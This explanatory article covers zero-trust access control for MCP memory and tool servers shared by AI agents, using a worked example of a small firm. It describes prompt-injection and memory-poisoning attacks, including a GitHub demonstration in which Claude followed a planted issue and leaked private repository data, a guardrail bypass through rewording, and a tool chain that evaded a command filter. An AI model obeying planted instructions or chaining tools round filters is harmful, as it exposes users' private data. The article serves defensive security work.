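# Zero-trust access controls for memory and tool servers used by AI agents

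## Agents, memory servers and zero trust

Zero-trust access control checks who is making each request to a computer system and whether they are allowed to make it, regardless of where the request comes from. Security engineers developed the idea for office networks and cloud services. It now matters for AI agents too, because agents increasingly store their memories and access their tools on servers that several agents and people share over a network.

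### Agents and their memory

An agent is a language model running inside a program, called the host, that lets it call tools and act over many steps. While a chatbot would answer a question about a failing software test, an agent can open the files, change a line, run the test, read the error and try again. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, and the host makes the call and returns the result to the model as more text. The model's context is everything it has as input at a given moment.

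That context is temporary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as episodic, meaning that it takes a task, reasons, calls tools, returns a result and resets, losing what it learned. A coding agent that works this way has to be told in every session which command runs the tests. With long-term memory, the host saves short notes outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into the context in later sessions. Anthropic's directory entry for *Mem0*, a hosted memory service, lists the typical uses: coding assistants that remember a project's conventions, support agents that recall a customer's history, and research that builds up over weeks.

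A file on a laptop may be enough for one agent with one user. The reason to use a separate server is to share memory. *Context MCP Server*, from the vendor Zep, describes a set-up in which an agent built by a company and an employee's preferred off-the-shelf assistant use the same store, so each can use what the other wrote.

A memory server's basic operations are store, search, update and delete. Mem0's product has eleven tools, including one that deletes a single memory and one that deletes memories in bulk. Zep has several tools for searching and for following links between people and facts, two for adding, and none for deleting. For access control, search differs from the other operations because neither the agent nor its user knows beforehand what it will return. A caller names the memory to be deleted, but a search sends a question, often in ordinary words, and the server picks the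 memories that seem to fit.

### A firm with three agents

For example, a small software firm might have two employees, Ana and Ben, and three AI agents that share one memory server. Ana writes the code with a coding assistant that reads and edits the firm's repository. Ben deals with customers and suppliers. His mail assistant reads his inbox, including mail from strangers, drafts replies and saves what seems worth remembering. The third agent, a summariser, runs at two every morning, when nobody is working. It reads the day's memories and writes condensed versions for the other two agents to use.

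Some of these memories are for everybody, such as the test command, the delivery address and the name of the hosting company. Others are not, such as Ben's notes on a dispute with a customer and Ana's notes for her salary review.

### The Model Context Protocol

The agents and the server need a common message format, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) supplies one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

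Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a code editor with an assistant in it. The server is the program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server. Ana's coding assistant needs the repository server and the memory server, so its host runs two clients.

A client first has to find out what a server can do. It sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tool definitions. For the firm's memory server, one entry in that list might look like this:

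```json
{
  "name": "search_memories",
  "description": "Find stored memories that match a query",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool, the description states what it is for, and the input schema specifies the inputs a call must contain, here a single piece of text. The host collects the definitions from all its servers and shows them to the model, which then chooses among them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. It also recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call. Ana can do that while she works, but nobody can refuse the calls the summariser makes at two in the morning.

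Suppose Ana asks for a change to the payment code, and the model decides to look up how the firm tests payments. The client sends a `tools/call` request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_memories

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
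    "name": "search_memories",
    "arguments": { "query": "how to test payments" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "coding-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lower part is the body, the message itself, which gives the tool, the inputs and some facts about the client. The lines at the top are headers. Two of them repeat the method and the tool name so that equipment between the client and server can route or inspect the request without reading the body. The server runs the search and returns the memories it found as text, in a result with the same number, 2. The host adds that text to the model's context, and the model continues.

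Nothing in this request proves who sent it. The client supplies the name "coding-assistant" itself, for debugging and compatibility, and any program could use the same name. The server needs separate proof, usually an access token in another header.

How much that omission matters depends on where the server runs. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies the local arrangement, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and the two exchange lines of text through the operating system. There are no headers and typically only one client, and the server's only protection is whatever guards Ana's computer account. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a remote server is an independent process with a web address, and it can handle many clients, which send their requests as ordinary web traffic. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026)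 states that messages mean the same in both arrangements, but anyone who can reach a remote server's address can send it one.

The firm's memory server has to be remote because three agents on different machines use it. The firm largely decides whether the server checks who is calling it. The specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but it only recommends this check, called authentication, for remote connections. The NSA reported in May 2026 that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to create, change or delete. Without that distinction, a program allowed to look up the test command can also erase Ben's customer notes.

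### Zero trust

Organisations traditionally put their defences at the edge of the network. A firewall kept outsiders out, and people who had logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of machines and files. An intruder who got past the edge could therefore move from one machine to the next with little to stop them. The usual reference on the alternative, zero trust, is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owners regard as compromised.

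"Per-request" means that the system must check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do this particular thing (authorisation) for each request, even after a successful log-in. Approval for one server does not extend to another. The detailed tenets are a little looser than the definition, since they refer to granting access per session and allow the check to have happened "sometime recently". MCP makes the strict reading easier to follow because the protocol has had no sessions since its July 2026 revision. Each `tools/call` arrives complete, so the server can evaluate it separately.

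Least privilege means giving each caller only the access it needs for its task, with separate permissions for reading, writing and deleting. Ana's coding assistant only needs to search memories and add new ones, so it should not have a tool that deletes memories in bulk, however well it has behaved so far.

The third element is the assumption of breach. The summariser may run on a machine in the firm's own office, which would have been enough to let it in under the older approach. Rose and colleagues ask defenders to act as if an attacker were already on the internal network, which means authenticating every connection and encrypting all traffic there, as they would anywhere else. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol guidance for tool designers advises checking the caller's permission on every call that uses the identifier of a stored item. An agent that comes across the identifier of one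 of Ben's memories would still need permission to read it.

NIST's architecture separates access decisions from their enforcement. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request based on the caller's identity, the rules and circumstances such as the time of day or the state of the device. The policy enforcement point sits on the path between the caller and the resource and lets the request through or blocks it. A firm can therefore put enforcement points in several places and apply one set of rules at all of them.

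An enforcement point's location limits what it can control. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport checkpoint. Everyone passes through security once, then passengers, staff and crew mix in the boarding area, all equally trusted, and the checkpoint can't control what they do there. They call the area behind the checkpoint the implicit trust zone, and much of zero trust involves shrinking that zone by moving enforcement closer to the resource being protected. In the firm's case, a gate in front of the memory server can establish that the coding assistant may call `search_memories`. But the search runs behind the gate, so the gate can't control whether it returns the test command or Ben's notes on the dispute. To control that, the firm needs access rules for individual memories.

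### Prompt injection and stored text

All of these checks concern the caller, but a genuine agent can still be following a stranger's instructions. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it do what the attacker wants. It works because a language model receives its user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all as text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from information. The NSA describes the effect as outputs that the next system treats as "executable prompts rather than passive content". The attacker needs no password or connection to the firm's servers. An e-mail to Ben is enough if it contains a sentence addressed to his assistant and the assistant acts on it. Any resulting call comes from the real mail assistant, with its real credentials.

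In an agent without memory, planted text disappears when the session ends, which limits the damage. With a memory server, another agent later reads what the first one wrote as part of its own trusted background, and that later session can look entirely clean. Designers can therefore no longer rely on the argument, described by Ding and colleagues, that an agent is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised.

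Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, name three properties that distinguish stored memory. It persists, so a bad entry can reappear in any number of later sessions. It accumulates, so many slightly biased notes can shift an agent's behaviour before any single one looks suspicious. It also spreads through shared stores and messages between agents.

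Agents can also come to trust stored text more over time. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent sometimes recorded it in its notes with more confidence than the user had shown. When the experimenters edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. They also cite work in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs. Deliberately planting such memories is known as memory poisoning, but similar failures can occur without an attacker. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent may use a months-old summary instead of fresh evidence simply because the summary matches the search better.

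An attack on the firm could go like this. A stranger posing as the hosting company e-mails Ben a new download address for the software packages the firm uses. The mail assistant stores the address as a useful fact. That night the summariser includes it in a note on setting up a new machine but leaves out that it came from an unverified e-mail. Two weeks later Ana gets a new laptop and asks the coding assistant to prepare it. The assistant searches the memory server, finds the note and installs packages from the stranger's address. Every call to the memory server came from one of the firm's own agents doing its assigned job, and none came from the stranger.

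## Who attacks these servers, and how

Some attackers of memory and tool servers have no credentials and look for an open server. Others hold someone else's credential, or one that grants too much access. An attacker who never connects to the server can plant text for an authorised agent to read, or run a tool server that the agent uses. A legitimate user or agent may also see someone else's memories, deliberately or by accident.

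### An outsider who finds an open server

In the simplest attack, the attacker needs only the server's address. They send a `tools/list` request and call whichever tool looks useful. On an open memory server, they can search in ordinary words, such as "password" or "salary", without knowing how the firm organises its data. They can write to the server just as easily, and a single false delivery address can mislead the firm's agents long after the firm has closed the server to outsiders. Other tool servers may expose customer records or files, or even let the attacker run commands on the machine.

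Server addresses are easy to find because search engines such as Shodan and FOFA index services on the public internet. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched both engines for text typical of MCP servers and collected 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 replied as live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone call their tools. Another 29% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, the standard way for a user to log in and grant a program limited access.

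Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one was a company's internal customer database that had mistakenly been left without a log-in, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40% therefore shows how often developers skip authentication, but it is weak evidence of how many secrets are exposed. It also leaves out servers on private networks, which the search engines cannot reach.

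Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including internet scanners, certificate logs, package registries and MCP directories. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 live servers, and Padilla ran automated security tests on 414 of them. The headline figure of 91.8% of tested servers without OAuth includes servers that used a fixed token or key. Only the third run counted servers whose tools worked without any credential, and it found 106 of 464 (23%). Padilla also reports testing only servers that required no authentication, so the 91.8% cannot be applied to public servers in general. The figure from Zhou and colleagues is the better estimate because it comes from a much larger set of servers and separates the kinds of log-in.

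Many of these servers don't last long. Of the 464 in the third run, 193 were gone three days later. Only 9 of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical disappeared.

### Flaws in the servers' code

Faulty code can expose data even on a server that requires a log-in. Padilla confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the maintainers. One document-search server pasted the caller's query straight into a database command. When Padilla added a condition that is always true, the server returned far more than it should have. A memory server with the same flaw could return every user's memories, regardless of the firm's rules on who may read them.

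Another server had a tool that fetched any web address a caller supplied. Response times indicated that the tool could reach the internal address where a cloud provider issues credentials to its own machines, so an attacker might have used it to steal a credential. Padilla also counted 687 tools that required no credential and appeared, from their names or descriptions, to run operating-system commands.

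Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, studied source code instead of live servers, so they have no figure for missing authentication. Between April and July 2025 they gathered project listings from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. In their analysis program, a language model suggests possible flaws, and fixed rules discard implausible ones.

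The program produced 27,123 reports. The largest groups were broken access control, such as tools that can read far more files than they need (9,111 reports), and injection, in which a caller's input runs as a command or query (8,669). The researchers tried to reproduce 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124. Most of the reports are therefore probably real, though the total is not a count of proven flaws.

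Nearly a third of the reports involve a sequence of tools. In one confirmed case, a server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, such as those that delete files, and a second tool that wrote files. An attacker could write the forbidden command into a file and then run the file. A firm that checks permissions one call at a time could approve both calls.

### Stolen and over-broad credentials

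Someone with a valid credential can get past the log-in. A thief with the token of Ben's mail assistant could search whatever the assistant may search and store memories, and the server's records would show the assistant as the caller. A thief with the coding assistant's token for the repository server could read or change the firm's code. The damage depends on what the credential allows. If the coding assistant's token also permits deleting memories, a thief could wipe the memory store, and the assistant could wipe it by mistake.

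Fixed tokens are a particular problem because they usually work until someone replaces them. Padilla found that some were predictable or empty. OAuth tokens can expire, but the NSA pointed out in May 2026 that the core MCP specification did not require developers to make them expire or to replace them regularly.

Servers that use OAuth often have flaws in the log-in procedure itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that let new client programs register automatically, and every one had at least one flaw. On 114 of them, anyone could register a program and choose any web address to receive the result of a log-in. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

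1. The attacker registers a program with an address the attacker controls.
2. The attacker sends a user a link to the server's genuine log-in page.
3. The user logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends a one-time code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for an access token.

The researchers confirmed the flaws without taking over anyone's account. The 119 servers they studied were a small, selected part of the 2,428 that used OAuth. They had to leave out many others, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the flaws may be less common on better-guarded servers.

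### Planted text and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate powers to do something the attacker could not do directly. An MCP server can be one, since many hold a credential for another service, such as a mail account, and use it on behalf of their callers. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) either did not check authorisation or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. Once a legitimate user has approved such a server's access to a mail account, anyone who can reach the server can read the mail through it without stealing a credential. Developers can fix this by tying each approval to the caller who obtained it.

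An agent can be a confused deputy too, and then checking the caller does not help because the caller is genuine. The best-known example involves the code-hosting site GitHub, whose official MCP server lets an agent read and edit a user's repositories. Invariant Labs, a security firm that sells defences for agents, describes its demonstration in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones.

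Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one with instructions for the agent, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The issue praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and suggested fixing that, starting by reading the README file in each of the author's repositories.

The user then asked Claude only to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted one, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude's desktop program asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

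PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* explains that the agent had such broad access because the server gave it the user's own credentials, which covered both public and private repositories. The tools in the demonstration were trustworthy and only the issue was malicious, so vetting the tools would not have prevented the leak, although the NSA attributes it to "malicious or compromised tools". A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented it, because the agent could not have read the private repositories even if it had obeyed the issue.

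Willison calls the conditions for such a leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Ben's mail assistant already gets private data from the memory server and strangers' text from the inbox. If Ben let it send mail without asking him, it would meet all three conditions. An attacker can also use a memory server to do harm without getting any information out, as with the false download address.

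GitHub (2025) has since announced that its server removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues by default. That would not have stopped the demonstration, which used plain sentences. The server also has an optional lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories from the agent if its author does not have permission to change the code. This defence is stronger, but it also stops the agent from reading outsiders' bug reports, which are a large part of what public issues are for.

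Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem through server changes alone, and suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. To enforce this limit, a firm has to check the agent's earlier calls as well as the current one.

A similar leak appeared in July 2026 in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically in response to repository events. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a public issue. The agent, which could read the organisation's private repositories, posted the contents of a private file in a public comment. A small change of wording got past GitHub's guardrails against this.

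### A malicious or compromised tool server

The operator of a hostile server can put instructions directly into the agent's context through a tool description or result. For example, the operator might instruct the agent to search the memory server and pass the results to one of the hostile server's tools. Researchers extracted a user's WhatsApp messages in a similar attack, using a tool description that changed after installation. The NSA also warns about tools that share a name. If two servers both offer `search_memories`, the host may call the attacker's version instead of the firm's.

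A hostile memory server is worse because its operator can read everything the agents store and choose what their searches return. An honest server becomes just as dangerous if an attacker takes it over through flaws like those that Padilla and Zha and colleagues found. The attacker may also obtain any credentials the server holds for other services.

### A legitimate user who sees too much

Suppose Ben asks his assistant which payments are due this month, and the search returns Ana's notes for her salary review because they are also about money. The memory server had no rules about who could read each memory, so the notes leaked without anyone tricking the assistant. A curious colleague could get the same notes on purpose by asking about salaries.

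On other tool servers, users more often ask for a particular file or repository, which may have its own permissions. But a bug can still mix up users. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes such a bug in the lockdown mode of GitHub's MCP server. When several people shared a server over the web, the server ran lockdown mode's queries for all of them with the credentials of the first person to connect. A proxy that identified every user correctly would not have prevented this, because the mix-up happened inside the server.

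### The NSA's list of weaknesses

The NSA's May 2026 guidance groups the weaknesses of MCP systems under eight headings. The first is access control, including missing log-ins and permissions that are too coarse. Another is weak handling of tokens and sessions, which lets attackers reuse stolen tokens or sessions. The warning about tokens still applies, but the one about sessions now applies mainly to servers on older versions of MCP, because the protocol no longer has sessions.

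Approval is also weak because a user may approve a server once and not be told when its tools or its access to data change later. On insecure serialisation (unsafe packaging of data for sending), the agency warns that servers often accept messages without strict validation, so what looks like data can contain code or instructions. Misconfiguration includes servers put to new uses without new restrictions, such as a weather service that someone later connects to sensitive information.

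The guidance also lists inconsistent behaviour as a threat. Two agents can interpret the same request differently depending on what they read earlier, and an attacker can prepare that earlier material. Denial of service is a threat because an attacker can exhaust a server with legitimate but very complex tasks.

The remaining weakness is poor logging, which doesn't let attackers in but may leave a firm unable to tell which memories they wrote or read. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.

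The table below lists the controls that address each attacker. An edge control checks a request before it reaches a server's own code.

| Attacker's position | Controls that address it | What edge controls do |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Authentication of every request | Block the request |
| Holder of a stolen or over-broad credential | Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions | Refuse expired tokens and calls outside the token's permissions, but let the rest through |
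| Outsider who plants text for an authorised agent | Prompt-injection defences, narrow access for the agent, rules for writing memories | **Nothing**, if the agent has permission to make the call |
| Malicious or compromised tool server | Approval of servers, checks for changed tool descriptions, isolation of each server | **Nothing** against hostile text that the server returns |
| Legitimate user or agent who sees another's memories | Rules on who may read each memory, applied during the search | **Nothing**, because the search runs behind them |

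## A checking proxy in front of the memory server

An identity-aware proxy sits between callers and a server and forwards a request only after checking who or what sent it. The firm could put one in front of its memory server instead of building a log-in into the server itself. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other organisations, sells a proxy of this kind called Cloudflare Access. Its public documentation covers the steps a search from Ana's coding assistant would go through.

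### A request through the proxy

A server normally listens on an open port, a numbered connection point that anyone who knows the machine's address can try. With a tunnel, the memory server doesn't need one. A small program beside the server opens an outbound connection to the proxy and keeps it open, and the proxy sends requests back through it. As Cloudflare points out, the firm's firewall can then block all inbound traffic. Someone scanning the internet for open MCP servers would get no response from the machine.

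The tunnel hides the server but doesn't check callers. The proxy's address is public, so without access rules, anyone could send requests through it to the memory server.

Ana's coding assistant sends its `tools/call` request to the proxy's address. The first request carries no proof of identity, so the proxy rejects it with status 401 (unauthorised) and sends the client information on where to log in. Cloudflare's *MCP server portals* describes this exchange. Ana's browser opens the log-in page of the firm's identity provider, which holds its staff accounts. After she logs in, the host gets an access token through OAuth and attaches it to later requests.

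The proxy then applies the firm's policy, which can list e-mail addresses, groups or countries. The policy can also require a device posture check, which tests the state of the computer, such as whether its disk is encrypted. A thief with Ana's password would then also need a computer that passes the check.

If the request passes, Access sends it down the tunnel with an extra header, `Cf-Access-Jwt-Assertion`. The header contains a JSON Web Token (JWT), which here is a signed statement of who the caller is. Cloudflare's *Application token* lists its fields, and the main ones for Ana's request would be:

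| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the statement | The firm's Cloudflare account |
| `aud` | The application it is for (the token audience) | The memory server |
| `email` | The address that the identity provider verified | ana@example.com |
| `iat` and `exp` | When it was issued and when it expires | Two times, in seconds since 1970 |

Cloudflare signs the statement with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. Following Cloudflare's *Validate JWTs*, the memory server should do this before it runs the search:

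1. Download the current public keys for the firm's account and check the signature.
2. Check that the issuer is the firm's own account.
3. Check that the audience is the memory server.
4. Check that the statement has not expired.

The audience check matters because Cloudflare uses the same key pair for all of the firm's applications. Suppose a contractor may open the firm's holiday calendar but not its memories. Access issues the contractor a statement for the calendar with a valid signature, and a memory server that checked only the signature would accept it. The server also has to keep downloading the keys, because Access changes its signing key every six weeks by default and the old key works for only seven more days.

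The statement identifies Ana but not her coding assistant. Cloudflare's portals pass on the client program's name in a separate header, but Cloudflare warns against using the name for access decisions because the client chooses it. Another program that Ana has logged in could therefore have the same access as the assistant, unless the firm's access tokens distinguish the two.

The server runs the search, the memories return by the same route, and the proxy logs the call.

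### A self-hosted alternative

Pomerium is a proxy that a firm can run on its own machines. iximiuz Labs' hands-on lesson *Tunnel a Local MCP Server Through Pomerium* puts it in front of a small MCP server that the internet cannot reach directly. The server's machine opens a tunnel to Pomerium with SSH, the usual tool for secure connections between computers. Pomerium has one policy for who may call the server and another for who may open the tunnel. The second policy stops an intruder from attaching a fake memory server to the firm's address.

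The lesson first sends a request without credentials. Pomerium returns a 401, and the tunnel's display shows that nothing reached the server. After the user logs in, tool calls work normally over the same route. Pomerium can also limit which client programs a logged-in user can connect with.

If the firm runs the proxy itself, its memory traffic stays off another company's network, but the firm has to maintain a machine that faces the internet. It would also have to change the lesson's set-up, which uses a self-signed certificate and a log-in service that Pomerium intends for testing.

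### Agents that run with nobody present

The summariser starts at two in the morning, when nobody can log in through a browser. The firm could give it a staff account, but khavan's *Service tokens and mTLS* warns that such accounts make attractive targets and that a bot can't provide a second proof of identity when the identity provider requires one.

Access has service tokens for this purpose. Each consists of a client ID, which works like a username, and a client secret, which works like a password. The program sends both in headers. In the signed statement that reaches the memory server, the client ID replaces Ana's e-mail address and the user ID is empty, so the server can detect that a program is calling.

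Service tokens last a year by default, according to Cloudflare's *Rotate a service token*. Someone who copies the summariser's token from a settings file may be able to use it for months. If the mail assistant shared that token, the proxy's log could not show which of the two agents had stored a false memory, and cancelling the token would stop both.

The firm can avoid this by giving each agent its own named token with a shorter life. Cloudflare's *Service tokens* explains that the name makes a token's activity easy to find in the logs and lets an administrator revoke it individually. Cloudflare can also send an alert a week before a token expires, so the firm can renew it before the nightly summaries stop. Renewing a token only extends its expiry date, so the firm has to replace the secret or delete the token to make a stolen copy useless.

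A client certificate is harder to steal than a service token. The summariser's machine holds a private key, and a certificate authenticates the matching public key. When the two sides set up an encrypted connection, the machine proves that it has the private key without sending it. This is called mutual TLS (mTLS) because both sides prove their identity. Someone who reads a request can copy a service token from its headers, but not the private key. An attacker who takes over the machine may still be able to use the key. The Barbican Identity Demo rates certificates as the stronger method but says they take more work, since somebody has to issue, renew and cancel them.

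### Many servers behind one address

As a firm adds tool servers, it must hand out more addresses and manage more log-ins. A portal puts all the servers behind a single address. Cloudflare's *Securing the AI Revolution* compares it to the page from which employees open all their work applications after one log-in. Ana would enter the portal's address in her coding assistant once, and the portal would list the tools of every server the policy allows her to use. Administrators can also hide individual tools.

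The portal puts the server's ID in front of each tool name, so the memory server's search might appear as `memory_search_memories`. When a call arrives, the portal reads that prefix, attaches the right credential and forwards the call. The prefix also keeps the names distinct when two servers both offer `search_memories`.

By default, Ana logs in with her own account to each server that uses OAuth. The summariser can't do that, so the portal has to attach the admin credential, which belongs to whichever account an administrator used when adding the server. If that was the administrator's own account, the summariser gets all of that account's permissions, so the firm should create a limited account for this purpose. Even then, the memory server can't distinguish between callers that share the limited account. The admin credential can also expire without warning, and the server then disappears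 from the portal until somebody notices.

Users can switch a server off in the portal, but this doesn't protect against prompt injection, because the portal also gives the agent a tool for switching servers on and off. An attacker could plant text instructing the agent to turn the server back on. Even then, servers that the administrator's policy forbids stay unavailable.

### Getting around the proxy

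A proxy doesn't protect the server from callers who can reach it another way. The firm might have opened a port for testing and forgotten it, or its hosting company might have given the server a second address. The blog post *Hardened admin auth on Cloudflare Pages* explains that sites on Cloudflare's own hosting service have more than one address, and a proxy on one leaves the others open. The firm can close its ports and use a tunnel, then test the setup by trying to connect from outside. The NSA also recommends regularly scanning the internal network for open or unapproved MCP servers, since servers may change ports.

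An attacker who can bypass the proxy does the most damage when the server trusts request headers without verifying them. Access also sends the user's e-mail address in an unsigned header. An attacker who reaches the server directly can put Ana's address in that header, and a server that reads only that header will treat the attacker as Ana. Checking the signed statement prevents this. Cloudflare requires the check unless the server is connected through its tunnel. Even with a tunnel, another program on the same machine may be able to reach the server, so a firm that assumes an intruder could already be inside its systems should keep the check.

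Employees can also bypass a portal. *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, by Gerstenhaber and Johnson, distinguishes two cases. In the first, called shadow MCP, someone connects an agent to a server that the organisation never approved. In the second, someone connects to an approved server at its original address, skipping the portal's policy and logs. Ana might do this simply because she found the address in a setup guide.

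Cloudflare addresses shadow MCP by inspecting traffic as it leaves the firm's computers. An MCP server can have any web address, so the inspection looks for the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header, which the July 2026 revision requires on every POST request a client sends. The firm can then block MCP traffic that didn't come through the portal, but it has to decrypt its employees' web traffic to read the header. The method misses personal laptops outside the network, and it can miss older clients that don't send the header.

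For an approved server, the more reliable remedy is to make it refuse direct calls. The firm's own memory server can do so with a tunnel. A memory service run by another company needs another restriction, such as accepting requests from the firm's account only if they come from the portal's network addresses. Microsoft follows a similar rule internally and recommends putting every remote MCP server behind one gateway, a proxy that handles traffic for a group of servers.

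### Servers on employees' own machines

A local server exchanges text with its host inside one computer, so its traffic never reaches a proxy. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Many of these servers may be harmless, but a firm's proxy has no record of what they do.

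One remedy is to look for them on the computers. Hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor list their servers in settings files, which remain even when the agent isn't running. Canale and Soulis built a Windows program that reads these files and also looks for programs that contact language models. They tested it five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 ordinary programs. It found every agent in most runs and raised no false alarms on programs that behaved like agents but contacted other services. But it detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it did not read settings files stored inside individual projects.

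A firm that has found a server still needs a way to control it. Gerstenhaber and Johnson suggest hooks, small checks that run inside the host after the model has chosen a tool and before the call goes out. A hook can block a call to a local server as easily as one to a remote server. But the firm would have to set up the same rules in every agent program its employees use, and an employee could switch to a program without them.

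The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of leaks. A local server could suit Ana's salary notes, which no other agent needs, but the test command and the delivery address have to be on a shared server.

### What the proxy's operator can read

The proxy has to decrypt a request to check it. Cloudflare's portal ends the encrypted connection from Ana's host and opens a new one to the server. The text of Ben's notes on the customer dispute would therefore pass through Cloudflare's systems in readable form.

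This access lets the firm have Cloudflare scan calls and results for material such as passwords or financial data and block any that match. But it might also let an intruder or a dishonest employee at the proxy company read the firm's memories. The NSA advises caution with proxies that interpret MCP messages, especially for sensitive data, because the products are still immature.

A firm that can't accept the risk can run its own proxy or keep its most sensitive memories off the shared server. The NSA also suggests adding signatures and expiry times to messages. The memory server could then detect a call that someone had altered or resent, although the operator could still read it.

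### What the logs must hold

If a false memory turns up, the firm needs to find out which agent wrote it and which agents have read it since. The NSA's guidance recommends recording the inputs and identities for each call and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The firm can later use the hash to check whether the server returned a particular text, without keeping a second copy of it.

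Because an attack can take weeks, an investigator needs more than single log entries. The NSA wants logs that let the investigator trace a sequence of actions across sessions. In the case of the false download address, the sequence is the mail assistant's write, the summariser's note and then the coding assistant's search. The logs should also help detect malformed or repeated requests and refused calls, and the firm should feed the logs into any security monitoring it already has.

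Products differ in what they record. The log view in Cloudflare's portal has five fields: the time, whether the call succeeded, the server, the tool and the duration. These don't show who called or what they searched for, so the firm would need more detailed records from elsewhere. Pomerium's log in the iximiuz Labs lesson has more. In the same format, the main fields for Ana's search would be:

```json
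{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:15:22Z",
  "email": "ana@example.com",
  "mcp-method": "tools/call",
  "mcp-tool": "search_memories",
  "mcp-tool-parameters": { "query": "how to test payments" },
  "allow": true,
  "allow-why-true": ["email-ok"]
}
```

This entry includes the caller, the input and the reason for the decision, but not the result. It would look the same if the search had returned Ben's private notes. The memory server therefore needs its own log, with the identifier of every memory it returns or changes. Both logs need protection too, since search queries and new memories can contain the same private information as the memory store.

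### Why a gateway is not enough

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* (2026), by an engineer whose team built a multi-agent system on MCP, argues that a gateway is necessary but insufficient. A gateway is a good place to check callers, apply policy and keep logs, but it covers only two of the four areas the engineer says need protection, and those only partly.

The first is the code that runs when an agent calls a tool. Of thirty MCP vulnerabilities reported in the first sixty days of 2026, thirteen let a caller's input run as a command. The second is the supporting software around the servers, such as test programs and administration pages, where another six were found. The engineer's team found a test program listening on its internal network with no log-in. Shutting it down took twenty minutes, but a gateway in front of the main servers would not have revealed it.

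The third area is what a server can reach by itself. In March 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Azure MCP Server that let an attacker supply a web address where the server expected the name of a cloud resource. The server then sent its own credential to that address. Checking who is calling doesn't prevent this if the caller has permission to use the tool. The article recommends limiting the addresses a server may contact and giving it only narrow credentials. The last area is tool definitions that change after the firm has approved them.

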